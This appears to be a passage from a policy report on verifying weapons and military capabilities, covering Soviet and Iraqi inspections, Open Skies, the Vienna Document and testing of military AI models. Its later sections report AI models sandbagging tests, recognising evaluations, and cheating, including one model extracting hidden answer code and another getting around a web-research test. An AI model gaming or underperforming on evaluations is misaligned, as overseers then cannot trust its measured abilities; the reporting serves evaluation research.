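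The collapse of the Soviet Union removed both obstacles. The plant's former director, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme. The plant now belonged to Kazakhstan, which had no reason to protect Moscow's secret. Kazakhstan invited an American team, which visited in 1995 and confirmed that the plant was inactive, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstans Stepnogorsk*. Many people believed that former Soviet officials had already sent vital equipment to Russia by then. In 2001, years after the plant had closed and workers had decontaminated it, Americans preparing to dismantle it found live anthrax spores in a pipe, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Foreign Stockpiles Cause Concern*.

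### What Iraq hid until 1995

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year in the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. Its inspectors confirmed that the material Iraq had declared was still there, but they did not search for undeclared work, some of which was going on in other buildings on the same site.

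Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines built around huge electromagnets that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign experts were looking for such an old method. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons, and samples from the nuclear site at Tuwaitha contained traces of uranium that did not match Iraq's declared work. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme within days. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design in Baghdad.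 When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days.

The inspectors behind these successes had rights no state had granted before, and Iraq still resisted. Charles Duelfer (2010), UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993, recalls that Saddam Hussein tested the inspectors from the start by surrendering only the most obvious missiles and chemical weapons. Within weeks, he writes, Iraq denied access to places known to hold weapons materials, and the Security Council held emergency meetings but could agree on little more than sending senior officials. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that Saddam became confident he could get through the inspections without fully cooperating.

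Iraq's biological programme stayed hidden longest, and UNSCOM exposed it mainly through import records. UNSCOM asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq and found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was enough for nearly two centuries, but growth media spoil within a few years. Iraq said that a health official had ordered too much and that rioters had destroyed some of it. About 17 tonnes remained unaccounted for, and in April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used the missing media to make biological weapons.

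On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, some of them at Al Hakam, a plant it had said made animal feed. It still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government, afraid of what he would reveal, then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It led inspectors to more than half a million pages of weapons documents in boxes on a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. It also disclosed a 1990 plan to build a bomb quickly from the uranium in its reactor fuel, which IAEA inspectors had been counting.

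Iraq made its first large admission five weeks before Kamel defected, in response to UNSCOM's questions about the growth media, although politicians later cited his defection as proof that inspections had failed. But by the time of that admission, inspectors had been in the country for four years, and they had visited Al Hakam in 1991 without exposing it. Kamel's defection led to more disclosures in two weeks than Iraq had made in the previous two years.

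### The opposite error in 2003

Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's forbidden weapons after the war. They had little reason to believe him, since Iraq had lied to them for years, but he was largely right. The American and British governments invaded in March 2003, mainly to remove weapons that no longer existed. Duelfer, who later became head of the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had essentially destroyed its stocks in 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, the report found that biological research continued until 1996, after which Iraq abandoned it and there was "a complete absence of discussion" of the subject.

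Iraq had carried out much of the destruction in secret and without inspectors present, so it had few trusted witnesses. PBS (2004) reports that Saddam's government also avoided keeping written records, which had helped it hide the weapons but now made it harder to prove that they were gone. Some of the surviving records raised further doubts. An air force document showed that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, some 6,500 fewer than it had declared. The missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Either poor wartime bookkeeping or a hidden stockpile could explain the difference.

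Saddam also had a reason not to clear up the doubt. The Duelfer report, as quoted in Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), called Iran the "pre-eminent motivator" of his weapons policy. He feared that Iran would attack if Iraq looked weak, but he needed Western governments to believe he was disarmed. The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* says he recognized the second need late. It also cites the Duelfer report's finding that scientists, afraid for their lives, kept promising Saddam new weapons, so even he could not be quite certain what Iraq had. Honest answers from Saddam would therefore not have given an inspector the full truth.

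UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, entered Iraq in November 2002 and made 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that slightly exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of those missiles. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

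How much those results should have changed a government's mind depends on how likely inspectors were to find weapons if Iraq had any. Suppose an official was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding them. After a search that found nothing, the official should have been about 67 per cent sure. If the inspectors' chance was 90 per cent, the official should have been about 29 per cent sure. The official's confidence should have fallen below 5 per cent only if the inspectors' chance was about 99 per cent. Iraq had denied inspectors access to sites in the 1990s, which gave officials a reason to assume that inspectors were unlikely to find weapons, and many of them did.

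The inspectors' failure to find anything was better evidence than most governments thought, partly because they had searched places suggested by American and British intelligence. Duelfer, who had expected to find more weapons, later called Iraq's decision to let the inspectors back in a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. But even occupying the country could not prove that Iraq had nothing left. The Iraq Survey Group could enter any building and question captured officials for more than a year, yet Duelfer told the Senate afterwards that he could not rule out a slim possibility of hidden leftovers, according to RFE/RL.

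### The American programme that Moscow would not believe was over

The United States also struggled to prove that it had ended its biological weapons programme, so Iraq's reputation for lying does not fully explain why Iraq could not prove its innocence. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and journalists watched the destruction of the stocks. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. Their leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that the KGB went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. Touring an empty army laboratory could not disprove one version of this claim, that universities and private companies had taken over the work.

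American deception had made this more believable. US agencies had been feeding Moscow false stories about their weapons research, and a double agent kept sending them after Nixon's announcement. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the 2012 history suggested these stories may have led to the huge expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from his interviews that the stories did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The claims are compatible if the stories influenced how much anthrax Moscow wanted rather than whether it would cheat. Soviet visitors who saw derelict bunkers and filling equipment in Arkansas in December 1991 reported that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.

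Inspectors had more success in South Africa, which disclosed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. It let IAEA inspectors go wherever they asked and gave them the operating records of its enrichment plant. The inspectors could then calculate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant should have produced and compare that with what South Africa handed over. The figures were consistent enough for the IAEA to accept the declaration. Unlike Iraq, South Africa had a complete set of records, a material that inspectors could weigh, and a government that wanted to be believed.

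### Counterparts for model weights

Inspectors would have some of the same sources of evidence as those in the Soviet Union and Iraq, whether a state wanted to hide a powerful military AI model or show that it had none.

| Evidence | What it exposed | Counterpart for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Biopreparat; Iraq's calutrons and filled warheads | Good, if enough people know about the model |
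| Imports | Iraq's growth media | Partial: chips, for large training runs only |
| Documents | Iraq's bomb design and biological weapons | Partial: training logs, contracts and test results |
| Sampling | The Sverdlovsk leak; undeclared uranium at Tuwaitha | Almost none |
| Access | False cover stories at Biopreparat; trucks loaded with calutrons | Weak for software, better for factories |

Defectors are the most useful source on hidden military AI, because engineers know which models exist and roughly what they can do. But Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had existed for 16 years before a senior insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West, and an AI project could have far fewer people who might defect. If one insider in 10,000 defects each year, a programme of 10,000 people loses one a year on average, while a team of 50 that secretly adapts an existing model loses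 one every 200 years. A defector's knowledge of software also becomes outdated quickly, whereas Pasechnik's descriptions of rooms and equipment were still useful to inspectors more than a year after he left.

A state has to buy chips, like growth media, before it can do the secret work. UNSCOM succeeded because Iraq had imported about 200 times as much growth media as its civilians needed in a year. Chip imports would not exceed civilian demand in this way, because commercial companies can use as many chips as they can get. Chips also aren't used up as growth media are, so a chip that has trained a secret model can return to ordinary work the next day.

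Digital records may be more revealing than Iraq's paper ones if somebody smuggles out a copy, because a single drive could hold far more than the boxes on the chicken farm. But the owner can also delete digital records faster, or alter them without a trace. Records that the prover committed to when they were made, using the hashes described earlier, would be much harder to falsify. They would resemble South Africa's plant records, but would cover only the machines that the prover had declared.

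Physical sampling has no real equivalent in AI verification. The pathologists' tissue samples were still informative after more than a decade, and spores survived in the pipe at Stepnogorsk after decontamination. A deleted model may leave fragments on a disk, but its owner can overwrite or shred the disk, and the model leaves no airborne traces. Access to a data centre also reveals less than access to a weapons plant, because a computer that runs a targeting model needs no special bunker or containment doors. A factory that could switch to making drones is more like Stepnogorsk, and inspectors there could look for launch rails or other equipment with no peaceful use.

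Proving that a model no longer exists would be harder than anything Iraq was asked to prove. Inspectors could watch a state delete the weights and still not know whether it had another copy, which might fit on a drive in somebody's pocket. If they had a 10 per cent chance of finding such a copy, an official who was 80 per cent sure that one existed should still be 78 per cent sure after they found nothing.

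## Whether rivals kept to negotiated transparency under Open Skies and the Vienna Document

Two European agreements, the Treaty on Open Skies and the Vienna Document, are a better test than the earlier cases of whether rivals will choose to open themselves to each other and stay open when relations turn hostile. Iraq let inspectors in because it had lost a war, and Moscow opened its biological laboratories only after a defector had exposed them. States photographed each other's territory from the air under Open Skies, and exchanged data about their forces and invited observers to large exercises under the Vienna Document. Both agreements worked for years, but by 2023 Russia had left Open Skies and stopped supplying data under the Vienna Document.

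### From Eisenhower's offer to the 1992 treaty

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The Soviet Union was the more secretive country, so it had more to lose from an equal exchange. A year later, American U-2 aircraft began photographing Soviet territory without permission.

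President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 34 states eventually joined the treaty. The first states signed it in March 1992, but it came into force only in January 2002. Members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020, according to Davis's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

Each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights: up to 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus combined, and 12 or fewer for every other state. The treaty annex published by the Federation of American Scientists gives Ukraine 12 and Portugal 2. Even a full quota meant less than one flight a week over Russia and Belarus, so the flights were better for checking where forces were based than for detecting sudden movements.

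The Moscow Times (2020) reports that the observed state got 72 hours' warning of a flight and 24 hours' notice of its route. The state could suggest changes to the route but could not declare any area off limits, and it could restrict a flight only for weather or safety reasons. The 72 hours' warning was enough time to hide a missile launcher, but not an airbase.

### Why each side could trust the pictures

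The Open Skies Treaty had states examine the equipment before a flight, because a state admitting a rival's aircraft might suspect it of carrying hidden sensors. It also had them share the images afterwards, because other governments might suspect the rival of doctoring them.

The Open Skies treaty permitted optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, but by the end of 2021 states had used only the two kinds of camera, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The cameras could have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, so objects closer together than that blur into one. A tank seven metres long and 3.5 metres wide measures about 23 of these units by 12, which is enough for an analyst to tell it from a truck but not to see what electronics it carries.

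Resolution depends on both height and the camera. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres will resolve about 15 from 1,000 metres, which would break the limit. Experts from several countries therefore certified each aircraft and its sensors together, using ground targets of known size to work out the lowest height at which the crew could use each camera. GKToday's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a page on an Indian educational website, says certification confirmed that the aircraft carried no unauthorized sensors or other systems and that no sensor exceeded the agreed resolution. Inspectors checked the aircraft again before each observation flight, and escorts from the observed state flew with it. The observed state could also supply the aircraft itself, which removed its fear of hidden sensors and allowed states without a suitable aircraft to take part.

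Any member of Open Skies could request copies of the images from any flight. Rival governments could therefore base their arguments on the same photographs, and other members could examine the photographs themselves.

A camera is fairly easy to certify because a painted target shows how much detail it can resolve. Newer equipment caused more suspicion. States could add a new sensor only if the treaty's commission in Vienna certified it and every member could buy it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group. When Russia asked in 2016 to put digital sensors on one of its aircraft, some people objected that Russia would gather more precise intelligence than other members could. A digital camera also relies on software, which inspectors can't check as easily as a lens and a roll of film.

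### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the two withdrawals

In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarized territory between Lithuania and Poland, to a total length of 500 kilometres. It said a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft. Other members said the limit violated the treaty. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over the territory, perhaps to influence the debate in Washington about whether the United States should leave the treaty.

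The dispute over Georgia was about sovereignty. The Open Skies Treaty forbade flights within ten kilometres of the border with a non-member state. Russia had recognized two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states, so from 2010 it applied this rule to its borders with them. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. In 2018 the dispute kept members from agreeing on flight quotas, and no regular flights took place that year.

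In 2017 the United States also limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet is based, and Russia reduced the number of airfields open to American aircraft. In 2019 Russia refused a Canadian and American flight over one of its military exercises, citing safety.

Most flights continued despite these disputes. In its compliance reports from 2005 to 2017, the United States expressed concern about Russia's conduct but never formally found a violation. It did so in the 2018 report, the first that Trump's administration drafted in full. No other member thought Russia's breaches were serious enough to endanger the treaty, but the United States left in November 2020. *The crash of Open Skies*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, notes that many people had thought the treaty favoured the United States, since NATO members flew over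 Russia more often than Russia flew over them.

After the United States withdrew, Russia feared that NATO members would pass it pictures of Russian territory, while Russia could no longer photograph the United States. In December 2020 Russia gave the other members about ten days to make legally binding promises to protect the data and keep all their territory open to observation flights, including areas with US bases. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Russia left the treaty in December 2021.

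The remaining 32 states pledged to continue, but they had lost access to most of the territory they wanted to observe. Graef calculates that almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over each other. The Russian Foreign Ministry estimated that the treaty had lost about 80 per cent of its area.

### Exercises just below the threshold

According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Vienna Document grew out of a fear that an army could use an exercise as cover for a surprise attack. The OSCE's 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. In 1975 they or their predecessors agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. They adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and the current one in 2011, both as political commitments rather than treaties.

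Under the Vienna Document, members exchange data each December on how they organize their forces, how many people serve in them and which major weapons they have. They must also notify each other before large exercises and invite observers to the largest. Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the thresholds, any one of which triggers the duty to notify.

| Size of exercise | Notify other states | Invite observers |
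|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

Vienna Document members can also inspect an area where they suspect military activity, but no state has to accept more than three inspections a year, so Russia's 56 partners had to share three. Separate evaluation visits check the declared data, and each state must accept between one and 15 a year, depending on how many units it has. The rules mainly cover ground forces and apply to air and naval exercises only in special cases, such as a landing from the sea.

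The thresholds gave states an incentive to divide large exercises into smaller ones. A state that holds an exercise of 36,000 troops must invite observers. If it declares three exercises of 12,000 instead, it only has to give notice, and if it declares five of 7,200, it doesn't have to do either. Davis reports in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* that NATO members accused Russia of doing this with a mixture of planned and snap exercises. In the best-known case, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad 2017 exercise, 300 below the threshold for observers. Western officials thought the real number was several times higher. Counting troops could not settle the argument, because the two sides also disagreed about which units belonged to the same exercise.

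Russia and NATO members both wanted to update the rules, but at different times. Before 2014 Russia made several proposals, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended an older treaty limiting conventional forces. Later in the decade NATO members became more willing, but Russia withdrew its proposals and demanded that NATO first stop trying to contain it.

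### The test of 2021–22

Under Chapter III of the Vienna Document, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity and expect an answer within 48 hours. If the answer does not satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting with the other government, and then a meeting of all the members.

Ukraine used this procedure in April 2021, when Russian troops gathered near its border. Russia reportedly stayed away from the meeting, and according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*, it never followed the recommendations that EU members prepared. In May it accepted a Swiss inspection in two regions near Ukraine, but the inspectors' report went only to OSCE members. Most of the troops later went home, but according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*, US intelligence found that much of their equipment stayed near Ukraine.

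The troops began to return in November. On 26 January 2022 Russia voluntarily briefed other members on an upcoming exercise with Belarus, which it said was too small to require notification. *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), a British statement to the OSCE, records that a week later Russia called fears of an invasion "hysteria". Several states then tried almost every procedure the Vienna Document offered.

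| Date in 2022 | Step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Latvia asks to inspect parts of two Russian regions | Russia refuses, reportedly citing Covid-19 |
| 9 February | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ask Belarus about the joint exercise | Belarus says it is below the threshold |
| 11 February | Ukraine asks Russia to explain its activity near the border and in Crimea | Russia misses the 48-hour deadline |
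| 15 February | Ukraine and other members hold consultations | Russia stays away |
| 18 February | All members are due to meet | Russia stays away |

Russia sent a formal reply on 14 February, a day late. It denied any activity that would require notice and refused to take part in the meetings, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. At the last meeting, the United States estimated that Russia had 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January, according to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022). Even 169,000 is more than 18 times the threshold for notification. Russia's denial could be literally true only if it counted this force as many small, unrelated activities.

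Other governments could tell that the troops were there without Russia's answer. Fox News published a commercial satellite photograph of new tents and shelters at a training ground in Crimea. On 19 February the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reported in *Ukraine Conflict Update 2* (2022) that Russian forces were at several training grounds in Belarus. It judged that they would need until at least the next day to gather in the south for an attack. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south.

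Davis concludes that the Vienna Document helped draw attention to the build-up but could not reverse it. Russia's refusals were also weak evidence of what it would do, because it had failed to explain itself both in 2014, when it seized Crimea, and in April 2021, when no invasion followed. Suppose an analyst put the chance of an invasion at 40 per cent and thought a government would refuse to answer 95 per cent of the time if it was planning to invade and 60 per cent of the time if it was bluffing. Russia's refusal should have raised the estimate only to about 51 per cent.

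Belarus's partial cooperation was more misleading. On 14 February it agreed with Ukraine that each would let the other observe its exercises. In a statement published by the OSCE (2022), Lithuania welcomed Belarus's willingness to talk. Ten days after the agreement, Russian troops crossed into Ukraine from Belarus.

### Data that an enemy could read

In early January 2022, Russia suspended visits to check its declared data, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). It then withheld the data due that December. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) dates Russia's formal notice to 16 January 2023. In the notice, Russia cited the Czech Republic's decision to stop applying the Vienna Document to Russia and Ukraine's refusal to take part in that year's exchange, and argued that anything it shared would reach both governments.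 A Russian diplomat told TASS, the state news agency, that Ukraine's armed forces might use the information.

This was partly an excuse, since Russia had started the war and stopped the visits before either government acted. But the worry was reasonable, because a list of units and weapons helps an enemy choose targets. The Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said in August 2022 that without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". The objection resembles Russia's demand under Open Skies that no pictures reach Washington. Sharing evidence with every member made it more useful to small states, but a state could not withhold information about itself from the rival it feared most.

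Most other members kept exchanging data. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* that 50 states had supplied their data by February 2023 and four more, including Ukraine, did so late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent no data for years. Russia said it had not renounced its obligations and would act based on how others met theirs.

It is unconfirmed whether Russia has resumed the exchange since then. Its delegates still attend the OSCE's security forum. In September 2026 they used the forum to accuse Western states of ending a series of military agreements, according to *ZAPAD SE ZAGLAVLJUJE U MILITARIZACIJI*, a Serbian news report by Novosti. Britain said in February 2026 that it was still waiting for Russia to answer its questions about aircraft entering NATO airspace the previous summer.

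### Satellites and shared evidence

Critics of Open Skies argued that its aircraft were redundant because military and commercial satellites often took pictures that were as good or better. This was largely true for the United States. In early 2022, governments and newspapers could follow the Russian build-up without treaty flights over Russia.

The argument was weaker for most of the treaty's members, which had no satellites. Satellites also follow fixed orbits, and clouds can block their view. For smaller European states, Davis writes, the flights were an independent source of intelligence. A state that buys pictures from an American company, or receives them from Washington, depends on the US government's permission. In March 2025, for example, Washington temporarily cut Ukraine's access to commercial images. In 2020 ten NATO members and two partner states said they would continue with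 Open Skies after the American withdrawal because of its "clear added value".

Shared pictures could show where forces were, roughly how many there were and what types of equipment they had, but not what a government intended. In 2022, French intelligence could see much of the same build-up as American intelligence, but judged a full invasion unlikely because it would harm Russia so much. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Vladimir Putin had assured him on 8 February that Russia would not make the crisis worse.

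Accurate counts also did not show how well the troops would fight. Many Western officials had a good estimate of the size of the Russian force but expected Kyiv to fall within days, because they misjudged the force's planning, supply and training, as well as Ukraine's ability to resist. Neither agreement covered these factors in any depth. Neither covered software, so a state could have declared its tanks correctly and admitted every inspector while replacing the programs that chose the tanks' targets.

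At an OSCE conference in June 2026, the organization's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernizing the Vienna Document. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) reports that he wants openness about offensive capabilities, and wants to replace the exchange of historical data with a shared, continually updated picture of military activity. This would be closer to capability verification than anything in the current document. It would also require states to reveal more, and more often, than Russia was willing to under the old rules.

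## Whether a verified test result predicts performance in war

A rival may accept that a score is authentic because a closed facility tested the right model and signed the result, but it still has to work out what the score implies about performance in war. Scoring 95 per cent on a targeting test does not mean the state will hit 95 per cent of its targets in combat. If a state scores only 40 per cent, it may be hiding a much better model, or it may have tested a good one under poor conditions.

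### One model, several scores

To take a test, an AI model needs a harness, the software that feeds it information, carries out the actions it chooses and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

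Astra's reasoning effort affected its score much more in one harness than in the other. Across six effort settings, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter with an older model's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. An intelligence service that made the same mistake would think one model was almost 13 times as good as another, when part of the gap came from the test software.

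OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when engineers let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without those settings, it had to work out each game afresh after every move. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the research organization METR also found in 2024 that on some other tasks, how testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version they tested.

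ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. A common harness is better for comparing two states' models. To estimate what it would face in a war, a rival would need to test the model in the harness the other state's armed forces use, and that harness may be as secret as the model.

The scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The 95 per cent ranges were also wide, at 5 to 40 hours for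 the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. METR considers none of the figures robust.

A rival that wants to know whether Sol can write good programs should count the cheating as a failure, but one that fears hacking should count it as evidence of skill, because a hacking tool also needs to find flaws in software. Two states would have to agree on the scoring rule before the test, because afterwards each would know which rule favoured it. They would also have to agree on who could publish an interpretation of the result. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

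### Hiding ability and faking it

A strong state can make its model fail a test on purpose, but a weak state cannot make its model pass at will. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory of AI testing on this asymmetry, drawing on Green and Laffont's 1986 work on claims that people can only partly verify. In this theory, a more capable AI agent can pass every test that a less capable one can and can also pretend to be less capable, but a less capable agent cannot pretend to be more capable.

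*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a similar result from the distinctions a model can draw. A test might show a drone's targeting model photographs of real tanks and inflatable decoys. A model that can't tell them apart has to give both the same answer, so it will make mistakes even if its owner wants it to pass. A model that can tell them apart may answer as if it couldn't, and Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can expose an exact imitation of a weaker model. Testing can therefore establish that a model is able to tell two things apart, but can't establish that it is unable to unless the model cooperates.

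Passing such a test also does not prove full competence. Mahran points out that being able to draw a distinction is necessary, but not sufficient, for a task that depends on it. The drone might recognize the tank and still steer badly. A high score reliably indicates a minimum level of ability only if the testers prevent cheating. A state could inflate its score by training the model on leaked questions or letting a hidden human operator help. Sol's conduct shows that a model may also find shortcuts that nobody planned.

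A state's incentive to hide its ability depends on the consequences of its score. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, a designer tests an AI agent and then decides what to let it do. Testing works as well as knowing everything about the agent if more capable agents also share more of the designer's goals. If they share fewer, testing is useless, and the designer does best to give every agent the same permissions. Rival governments face a similar problem because a strong state planning a surprise has the most reason to look weak, so tests will be least informative about the states that most worry their rivals.

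Repeated testing can add to the temptation to underperform. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) describes settings in which monitoring results can determine what an agent is later allowed to do. A government that expected a high score to bring tighter export controls would likewise have a reason to underperform.

### What experiments have found about sandbagging

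The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether skilled examiners could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests, and another team had to identify those two. After 160 hours, the examiners had classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

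Further training on a single correct example restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Capability verification may not need that proof, since a verifier that obtains the true score doesn't need to know whether its rival tried to conceal it. But the rival would have to let the verifier train a copy of its military model inside the closed facility. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their models may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for other reasons, and that all their tests had clear right answers.

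A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to sort 746 records of AI activity into tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time and the weakest about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest release did best. The study did not measure whether models act on this recognition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 acted on it when it guessed that it was taking a particular web-research test and used the ability being tested to get around the test.

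A test of a rival's military model in a sealed facility would probably be easy for the model to detect, because it would receive no real orders or radar data. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem to malware that stays inactive until it reaches its target.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The best-documented attempt to take a military AI from testing into the field began with simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between two aircraft. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose eight teams, ranging from a university institute to the defence company Lockheed Martin. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how they built the simulator and a series of opponents, from one that flew straight at constant speed to one that had learned by fighting earlier versions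 of itself. The teams received these opponents in advance to train against. Their programs then fought the opponents in trials in November 2019 and January 2020, and fought each other in May.

In the final, held over three days in August 2020, the teams' programs fought the organizers' and then each other, and the top four went into a knockout round. The winner, a program from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the trials.

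Five wins are weak evidence even of how well the program fights in the simulator. A program that won only 55 per cent of its fights against this pilot would still win five in a row about one time in 20. Another pilot might also have done better. The conditions were simpler than a real fight, with one aircraft on each side, armed only with guns. The organizers gave the pilot a virtual-reality display meant to match the information the program received, including the enemy's distance, relative altitude and closing speed. Neither side had to find the enemy with a radar that might fail or be jammed. According to The Washington Times (2024), the program had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

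In December 2022, DARPA moved AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Four organizations flew different programs over several days, with a safety pilot on board to take control if needed. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems and some differences from the simulated results, but does not give the size of those differences.

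By September 2023, the programme had completed 21 test flights (DefenseScoop, 2024), and the X-62A had flown against a human-piloted F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), this was the first time an AI had done so in the air. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. A rival that had verified the software at the start would therefore have verified a quite different version from the one that flew in September.

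The Washington Times reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force's research laboratory would say who won the dogfights between real aircraft, so outsiders had a score only for the simulated ones. The flights were useful in showing at least that AI could control a real fighter in close combat. But they were duels at visual range, without missiles fired from a distance, ground defences, damaged communications or wingmen.

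### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

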